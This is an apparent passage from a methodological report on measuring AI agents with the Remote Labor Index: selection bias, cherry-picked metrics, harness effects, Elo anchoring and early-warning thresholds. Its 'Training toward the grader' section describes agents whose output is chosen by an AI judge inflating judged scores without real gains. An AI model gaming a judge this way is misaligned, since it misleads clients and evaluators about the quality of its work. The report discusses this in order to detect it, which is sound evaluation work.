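Changing the tasks can raise a score more than any new model does. If RLI's designers added 60 projects that agents complete half the time, an agent with six passes out of 240 would have 36 out of 300, and its pass rate would rise from 2.5% to 12%. Excluding tasks that AI can do lowers the score. RLI's designers left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and Epoch dropped a chart-making task that a model could do.

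A hard benchmark can show a false gain if its designers keep only tasks that a current agent fails. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing each of 1,000 tasks. The designers run it once, discard the 100 or so tasks it passes and keep the other 900, so its recorded score is 0%. A new agent with the same ability will pass about 90 of the 900 tasks, and the score will rise to 10%. The original agent would do just as well on a second attempt. The false gain is smaller if agents usually pass or fail the same tasks each time, but it disappears only if they always do.

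The evaluator can reveal the error by rerunning the old agent on the final set of tasks and using only the new result. Rerunning old agents also helps whenever the tasks, judging rules or harness change, as RLI's harness did between 2025 and 2026. If an old agent is no longer available, the evaluator can at least compare scores on the tasks that appear in both versions of the benchmark.

### Choosing the metric or the best result afterwards

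In RLI's launch results, some agents ranked higher on one metric than on another, so their developers could make them look better by choosing which to report. Besides the pass rate and Elo ratings, Mazeika and colleagues report the total value of the projects each agent completed and "autoflation", the percentage saved if clients use the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI, for each project. Manus came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last on pass rate, rating and dollar value, but the order of the agents between them changed. ChatGPT agent had the third-highest rating but only the fifth-highest pass rate. Grok 4 passed one more project than GPT-5, but the projects it passed were worth a total of $858, compared with $1,180 for GPT-5.

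If an evaluator compares two equally good agents on five independent metrics at the 5% significance level, there is a 23% chance that at least one metric shows a significant difference. Real metrics overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but it is still above 5%. Naming one main metric in advance solves this problem. The Center for AI Safety has kept the pass rate as its primary metric.

Developers can also test many versions of an agent and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the highest score violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that the sample of results is representative. If 27 equally good variants are each rated with a standard error of ten Elo points, the highest-rated one will seem about 20 points better than it is, on average.

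On a pass/fail test that agents almost always fail, reporting the best of many variants can nearly double the apparent pass rate. If 27 variants all have a true pass rate of 2.5% on 240 tasks, the average variant passes six tasks, but the luckiest will pass about 11, for a pass rate of nearly 5%. A score that falls when someone repeats the test is a sign of this exaggeration. Evaluators should ask how many variants a developer tried, and retest the chosen one on new tasks or at least run it again on the same ones.

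### Training toward the grader

Developers can also improve a score by training a model on whatever the grader rewards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that including more Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model got better at that kind of prompt but did not improve on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

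Selection by an imperfect judge has the same effect even without training. Suppose 2.5% of an agent's drafts would pass an AI judge and 2.5% would satisfy a client, but the correlation between the judge's scores and real quality is only 0.3. The agent now writes 16 drafts of each project and submits the one that the judge scores highest. The AI judge's pass rate rises to

1 − 0.975^16 = 33%

If scores and quality follow bell curves, selection raises the share of work that would satisfy a client from 2.5% to only about 7%, while the AI judge's pass rate rises to 33%. If scores and quality were uncorrelated, the judge's pass rate would still rise to 33%, but the real pass rate would stay at 2.5%.

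A similar effect may have contributed to the errors of RLI's AI judge. In the 2026 harness, an AI critic opened each deliverable and took screenshots, and the agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Faults that the critic could detect were therefore less likely to remain, but a similar AI judge could miss the same faults the critic missed. The Center for AI Safety does not test this explanation. An evaluator could test it by running the same model with and without the critic and comparing how much the critic raises the pass rate under each kind of judge.

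If the AI judge's scores rise much more than human judges' scores, the agent has partly learned to satisfy the AI judge. The best protection is a final test on tasks the developer has never seen, scored by a judge that played no part in training the agent or choosing its drafts.

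## Checking early scores against later success and setting a warning rule

Mazeika and colleagues published the first Remote Labor Index (RLI) ratings, covering six agents, in October 2025. They wrote that models were "steadily improving relative to each other" and that newer ones generally did better. Scale Labs made the claim stronger on its July 2026 leaderboard, saying that newer models "consistently" ranked higher. An evaluator can now check this claim against the agents' release dates and 2026 pass rates.

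### The launch ratings and release dates

The human professional has a rating of 1,000, and the agents have ratings between 411 and 509. GPT-5 appears twice in the table because it ran in two harnesses. The fifth column shows how often each agent should match the professional, calculated from its rating with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Agent | Date | Harness | Rating | Pass rate implied by the rating | Recorded pass rate |
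|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Command line | 411 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Manus | June 2025 | Its own | 509 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Command line | 468 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Its own | 454 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Command line | 436 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Computer use | 431 | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Computer use | 441 | 3.9% | 2.1% |

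For Manus, the date is the month when it produced most of its deliverables. The other dates are when developers released the versions tested.

Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the claim, since it is one of the two oldest agents and has the lowest rating. Among the others, later releases generally rated lower, with ratings of 509 in June, 468 and 454 in July, 436 in August and 441 in September. If we count GPT-5 once, in its better harness, 13 pairs of agents come from different months, and the newer agent has the higher rating in only five of them. Without Manus, which is a product rather than a single model, the newer agent rates higher in five of nine pairs.

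The harness explains part of this. The two agents with their own harnesses, Manus and ChatGPT agent, rated well for their age. Among the models that ran through a command line, Grok 4 and GPT-5 rated above the older Gemini, but GPT-5 rated below the older Grok 4. In the computer-use harness, Sonnet 4.5 rated ten points above the older GPT-5, but it also had extra instructions to check its work with screenshots. Newer models did better in three of the four comparisons within a harness, which is weak support for the claim.

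Some of the 98-point spread could also be luck. If all seven entries were equally good, and judges compared each pair on 25 projects and always picked a winner, the highest and lowest ratings would differ by at least 98 points about one time in nine. If judges called half of the pairs equal, a spread this large would occur less than 1% of the time, because counting ties as half a win makes the ratings vary less. The ratings therefore probably reflect some real differences between the agents. But they cover only four months of releases, too short a period to show steady improvement even if the order had been perfect.

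### Checking the human anchor

The ratings also imply a pass rate for each agent. Manus's rating of 509 implies that it would match the professional on 5.6% of projects, but it did so on 2.5%. Gemini's rating implies 3.3%, but its actual rate was 0.8%. Both implied rates are just above the upper ends of the exact intervals around the observed rates, which are 5.4% for Manus and 3.0% for Gemini. Over all seven entries, the ratings imply about 69 passes in 1,680 attempts, while the judges recorded 27.

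An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can't produce this gap, because it matches every competitor's expected wins, including the professional's, to its actual wins. If the ratings imply too many passes for one agent, they must imply too few for another. Here the implied pass rate is too high for every agent, so giving some comparisons more weight than others can't explain the gap.

The treatment of ties doesn't explain this discrepancy either. If RLI's half-win rule also applied when an agent's work was as good as the professional's, the ratings should imply fewer passes than the judges recorded, but they imply more.

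Two other explanations are possible. The software may have pulled extreme ratings toward the rest, as adding imaginary wins and losses does, or the fit may have used the judges' verdicts from before the audit removed false passes. Mazeika and colleagues describe neither in their appendix on the fitting.

Whatever the cause, the ratings place the agents too close to human level. Based on its pass rate alone, Manus would be 636 Elo points below the professional, but the ratings put it 491 below. For Gemini, the gaps are 830 and 589 points. If the software compressed the ratings, it may also have reduced the gaps between agents. Manus leads Gemini by 194 points based on pass rates and by 98 in the ratings, although the 194-point estimate has a standard error of about 143 points. An evaluator could use the launch ratings to tell which agents judges preferred, but not how far any of them was from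 doing the work.

### The best pass rate since launch

The best pass rate on RLI has risen about sixteenfold in just over a year. The last column of the table converts each increase to the Elo scale by comparing the agent's odds of passing with those of Manus at launch.

| Published | Leading agent | Passes out of 240 | Pass rate | Elo points above Manus at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 0 |
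| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | 92 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 346 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | 575 |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November result from Anthropic's published comparisons. It also gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. All three rates correspond to whole numbers of passes out of 240 (99, 51 and 50), as they should if the agents attempted the full set. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies RLI as one of the largest gains among Anthropic's official benchmarks for the model.

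Fable 5's July score first appeared as 16.1% (Import AI, 2026). 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology article, explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The first score fits 35 passes out of 218, and the later score of 15.8% fits 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 seems to have passed three of the remaining 22. Before those results arrived, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 14.6%, if it failed all 22, to 23.8%, if it passed them all. Publishing both limits when an evaluation is incomplete prevents readers from mistaking the effect of an interruption for a gain or a loss.

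The total rise of 575 Elo points, give or take about 150, is almost six times the spread of the launch ratings. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from Manus's six passes. At the average pace since launch, about 45 points a month, the gap between the best and worst launch agents equals roughly two months of progress.

Hinchcliffe notes that the leading score has doubled about every three months and warns against projecting this forward. A rate of 41.3% can double only once more without exceeding 100%. Log-odds have no ceiling, but a steady rise in them is still an assumption, and the gains so far have been uneven. The best agent gained 92 points in the first step, 254 in the second and 229 in the third.

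Most of the progress before July 2026 was too small for pass rates to detect. The July leaderboard included successors to four of the launch agents, and Scale Labs had tested these successors in late 2025 or earlier in 2026. Manus went from six passes to seven, GPT from four to six, Gemini from two to three, and Claude from five with Sonnet 4.5 to nine with Opus 4.5. Every successor did better, but the combined total only rose from 17 to 25 passes, each out of 960 attempts, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time. Pairwise ratings should be most useful in cases like this.

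### How much of the rise came from the harness

The agents of 2026 had much better working conditions than those of 2025.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default in the computer-use harness | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending | Under $30 in every case, $2.34 on average | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Tools | Command line or basic desktop, with image, speech and video generators | Full desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a GPU when needed |
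| Checking | Left to the agent | A separate critic agent that sends work back for revision |

Raising the spending limit alone would probably have changed little in 2025, because the agents stopped long before they reached it. The Center for AI Safety says that agents tend to overrate their own work and that the critic helps turn extra spending into better deliverables. It has not published a figure for the critic's effect or results for the 2025 models in the 2026 harness, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness.

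The results do allow a rough limit on how much the new harness contributed. GPT-5.5, the weakest of the three agents in the July update, had most of the new advantages and passed 15 projects, which puts it 166 Elo points above Manus at launch. If the model in GPT-5.5 is at least as good as the one Manus used in June 2025, the new harness added at most 166 points. Fable 5 was another 180 points ahead, and a better model would have to explain most of that gap.

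Two problems weaken this argument. With so few passes, the true figure behind the 166 points could be anything from about zero to 330. A harness may also help a strong model more than a weak one. A critic that points out a fault in a 3D model helps little if the agent can't fix it, so Fable 5 may have gained more from the critic than GPT-5.5 did. In that case, part of the 180-point lead required both the model and the harness.

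Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 give the cleanest comparison because both ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same desktop and critic. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but this mostly offset its higher price per token. It passed 38 projects to Opus 4.8's 20, a lead of 126 points, which is good evidence that Fable 5 was the better model.

To separate the two causes, an evaluator needs results for an old and a new model, each in both the old and the new harness. RLI lacks results for an old model, such as GPT-5, in the 2026 harness. Getting them would cost up to $12,000, at $50 per project, and take about 137 hours of judging. The pass rates might still be inconclusive, since an increase from six passes to 15 has a p-value of 0.07. Judges could instead compare GPT-5's deliverables from the two harnesses directly, which is a more sensitive test.

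### What the launch ratings predicted

The pass rate rose, as the claim of steady improvement suggested it would, but the rise is only weak evidence that the ratings can predict later success. The ratings themselves did not rise with release date. An evaluator who had never seen them would also have predicted a higher pass rate, because a rate of 2.5% has little room to fall and AI models had been improving on most other benchmarks for years.

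The ratings were no better at predicting which developer would lead. Sonnet 4.5 was fourth of the six launch agents, 68 points behind Manus, yet Anthropic's models took the lead in every later round in the table. Manus 1.6 Max, the successor to the top-rated agent, passed only seven projects. The ratings describe the agents of 2025, so it isn't fair to judge them by what the developers built next. But the results show that a lead near the floor can disappear within one or two releases.

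The ratings agree fairly well with the launch agents' pass rates, with a rank correlation of 0.86 over the seven entries. This agreement isn't independent support, because Mazeika and colleagues included those passes and failures in the fit.

The launch ratings also gave no basis for predicting when the pass rate would rise or by how much. They had no trend over time from which to estimate a date. Estimating the size of the rise requires a reliable distance to human level, but the anchor was off by 145 points for Manus and 241 for Gemini.

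A stronger test would compare ratings of the 2026 agents with their pass rates, but neither the Center for AI Safety's July update nor the July leaderboard includes new ratings. Scale Labs still describes the Elo score as one of four metrics but lists only pass rates.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs could still run this test with deliverables they already have. If one scale described both the judges' preferences and the pass rates, judges would prefer GPT-5.5's deliverables over Manus's about 72% of the time. The figure would be about 78% for Opus 4.8 and 88% for Fable 5. These predictions are rough because Manus had only six passes. Comparing each of the three agents with Manus on 100 projects would take two judges at least 174 hours in total. The two organizations should report separate results for projects that both agents failed, since those would show whether preferences between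 failures contain any information about passing.

### Other tests that left the floor

Sudden rises also happen on benchmarks other than RLI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Later that year, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* described the benchmark as saturated, with a score of 99.9%. An evaluator tracking only the standard harness would have seen a large jump, to 62.7%, but not saturation.

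Epoch AI saw a similar change on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A game like this suits early measurement because each losing run ends at a definite point, so an evaluator can record how far the agent got. The evaluator can then easily check whether that distance predicts later wins, which makes the game a better place to test a warning rule than freelance design work.

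On Epoch's own staff tasks, a high graded score has not yet led to passes. Hong and colleagues recount that in a February trial, a senior researcher tried to automate his job with AI, and it failed every task. The leading models have since met 65% of the rubric items on a larger set of tasks, but Hong confirmed in November that none had met the standard for employees. An evaluator who took the 65% as a sign that passes were close would so far have been wrong, though without that score there would be no measure of progress.

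Early measurement has worked best on narrower tasks. Hu and colleagues, for example, used smaller models' tiny chances of success on a programming test to forecast a pass rate. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a graded measure improved before the scores did, but it did not show when the scores would rise. Neither approach is easy to apply to RLI, where attempts are expensive and people have to judge the results.

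### Linking scores to pass rates

Before a rating can serve as a warning, an evaluator has to estimate how much a higher rating raises the chance of passing. A simple model of this link is

log-odds of passing = α + β × (rating / 173.7)

Here α sets the difficulty of the tasks, and dividing by 173.7 converts Elo points to log-odds units. If β is 1, a lead in the ratings becomes an equal lead in the log-odds of passing. If β is 0, judges prefer the better-rated agent's work, but it passes no more often. A value between 0 and 1 means some of the lead comes from qualities that don't help an agent pass.

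RLI's launch results are far too sparse to estimate β. Suppose six agents have ratings spaced evenly over 98 points and each attempts 240 tasks. With pass rates around 2.5%, the standard error of β is about 0.9, which is too large to tell a perfect link from none. On easier tasks, with pass rates around 50%, it falls to 0.27.

The easier tasks should be of the same kind as the hard ones. If a hard project is to design and animate a set of earbuds, an easier version might ask for a single model without animations. Judges rate the agents by comparing their failures on the hard projects, and the evaluator then checks whether those ratings predict passes on the easier ones. The ratings and pass rates come from different deliverables because a lucky attempt counted in both would raise both and make the link between them look stronger than it is.

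Errors in the ratings have the opposite effect. With 25 decisive comparisons per pair, the ratings in this example are so imprecise that a true β of 1 would be estimated as about 0.6 on average. More comparisons or a wider range of agents would reduce this bias. RLI now has a suitable range of agents, with pass rates from below 1% to over 40%.

A link found on easy tasks may not hold on hard ones, because a hard project may need a skill that the easy version never tests, such as keeping a house's appearance the same in every view. An evaluator can check for this by estimating β at two or more levels of difficulty. If β falls from 0.9 on easy tasks to 0.4 on moderately hard ones, assuming a value of 0.9 for the hardest tasks would be unjustified. If β stays the same, the extrapolation is more credible but still uncertain.

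Results from current models are one reason for caution. Fable 5.2 passed almost twice as many RLI projects as Opus 5.5, a lead of 166 Elo points. Yet Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5.5 is still slightly ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two benchmarks on which a judge assesses the deliverables. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the judges are wrong, but an evaluator who had only those two results would have expected Opus 5.5 to do better on RLI's freelance projects.

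### Keeping the measurements comparable

A warning rule compares new agents with old ones over months or years, so the evaluator has to keep the set of tasks, the instructions to judges and at least one harness the same.

A frozen harness soon becomes outdated, and its results will then understate what people can do with a new model. The solution is to test each new model twice, once with the frozen harness to measure how much the model has improved, and once with the best available harness to measure what the agent can do now. A warning about risk or jobs should use the second result.

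An evaluator can't keep judges' standards fixed, because some judges leave and those who stay get used to better work. Each round should therefore include old agents' deliverables, without telling the judges which are old, and some comparisons should be between two old agents. If judges preferred Manus to Gemini 64% of the time in the first round and now do so 81% of the time, their standards have changed, since the deliverables have not. With 100 comparisons in each round, this 17-point change is about the smallest that an evaluator can reliably detect.

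Today's judges should also give new pass/fail verdicts on old deliverables that passed and some that narrowly failed, to check whether standards have changed. Stricter judging would make the pass rate understate progress, and more lenient judging could account for all of an apparent gain.

### Setting the threshold

Before testing a new agent, the evaluator should decide how large a lead will trigger a warning. Otherwise it is tempting to dismiss an inconvenient result as luck or to lower the threshold for a convenient one.

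The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible errors. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary tests or a delayed release. A miss means that people are unprepared when agents start to succeed. If a miss costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_false, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a real gain is above

C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as costly, the evaluator should give a warning at a probability of only 10%.

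The table applies this to a case where judges compare a new agent with an old one 100 times, with no ties. The new agent's true lead is assumed to be either zero or 98 Elo points, with both equally likely beforehand. The last two columns give the average loss per decision, counting a false alarm as 1.

| Lead that triggers a warning | False alarms if there is no lead | Misses if the lead is 98 points | Average cost if both errors cost 1 | Average cost if a miss costs 9 |
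|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 28% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 50 points | 8% | 9% | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 80 points | 1% | 31% | 0.16 | 1.40 |

Of the three thresholds, 50 points is best when the errors are equally bad, and 20 points is best when misses are much worse. There is no special reason to use the usual 5% significance level here. For two agents and 100 comparisons, it requires a lead of about 70 points and would miss a true lead of 98 points more than a fifth of the time.

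These error rates cover only whether judges really prefer the new agent's work. The more an evaluator doubts that this preference predicts passing the task, the lower the probability they should assign to a real gain.

The warning threshold must also be below the level that matters, by at least as much as agents are likely to improve between two rounds of testing. Suppose that level is a 10% pass rate, which is 255 Elo points above Manus's 2.5%. A warning triggered only when an agent reaches 10% would give no advance notice.

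RLI shows how hard that margin is to choose. When Opus 4.6 took the lead, the top score had risen 92 points since RLI's launch. Another gain of that size would have raised the pass rate from 4.2% to 6.9%, but it rose to 15.8% in the next round. An evaluator who then expected another gain of 254 points would have predicted about 45%, close to the 41.3% that Fable 5.2 achieved. One good forecast out of two is no basis for trusting this method, and the bad forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error.

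A rule with a 100-point threshold would not have triggered a warning at Opus 4.6, and the next update would have taken the best agent past 10%. A 50-point threshold would have triggered one if Opus 4.6's rating had matched its pass rate. A good threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, but the example supports pairing a low threshold with a first response that takes little effort, such as testing more often, rather than using a high threshold that leads directly to drastic measures.

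### A worked example

A new agent leads an old one by 98 Elo points, the full spread of the launch ratings, and the old agent's pass rate is 2.5%. If the lead carries over fully to passing, the new agent's odds of completing a project are 1.76 times as high:

0.025 / 0.975 × 10^(98/400) = 0.045

These odds correspond to a pass rate of 4.3%. If the link fails completely, the rate stays at 2.5%.

Distinguishing a 4.3% pass rate from 2.5% with 80% power takes about 1,600 tasks per agent, nearly seven times as many as RLI has. At $50 per task, this could cost $80,000 for each agent, and two judges per deliverable would need more than 600 hours. If β is 0.5, the pass rate would rise only to 3.3%, and detecting that would take about 7,000 tasks. But judges need only about 100 decisive comparisons to detect the lead in the ratings. The evaluator therefore gets the warning long before anyone can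 confirm it on the original tasks, and has to decide what to do in the meantime.

A sensible next step is to test both agents on easier tasks. If the old agent passes half of them, a full 98-point gain would raise the pass rate to 64%, which takes about 200 tasks per agent to detect. There are three main outcomes:

- The new agent passes more of the easy tasks, and about as many more as its rating suggests. The evaluator should plan for a pass rate of 4.3% on the hard tasks and test the next model sooner.
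- It passes no more of them than the old agent. The judges may be rewarding polish, so the evaluator should investigate their preferences before reporting any progress.
- It passes more of the easy tasks, but the pass rate on the hard ones stays flat in round after round. The hard tasks probably require something that the easy ones don't test, and the evaluator should look at which requirements agents still fail.

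Ratings are most valuable when progress comes in small steps like this one, because larger steps are visible without them. About 100 tasks per agent are enough to tell 4.2% from 15.8%, so RLI's pass rates alone could reveal the jump of July 2026. Ratings could have helped in the months before it, when successive agents passed six, seven, nine and ten projects and chance could explain all the differences.

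### Early warnings in safety frameworks

AI developers use the same idea in their safety frameworks, which are their policies on what precautions to take as models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, calls for early-warning evaluations that should leave a safety buffer between an alert and the point at which a model reaches a critical level of capability. In the first version, the company aimed to repeat its tests every time effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The buffer has to cover whatever a model might gain between two tests, the same margin that was so hard to set for RLI.

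Developers also combine several kinds of evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's system card, or safety testing report, for those models, covering evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, including tests for biological threats, along with a general capability index and a report by METR. A general index can show that a new model is well above the trend even when it still fails every dangerous task. As with RLI's ratings, though, someone has to establish that a higher index goes with a higher chance of success on the tasks that matter.

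For dangerous capabilities, evaluators can rarely wait for that evidence from the real tasks. A miss could do far more harm than a false alarm, so there is good reason to set a low threshold and test with the best harness a determined user could build. The easier tasks used to check the link also become outdated as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly while becoming harder to measure, so evaluators have to keep adding harder tasks and rerun the old agents on them before the next model arrives.
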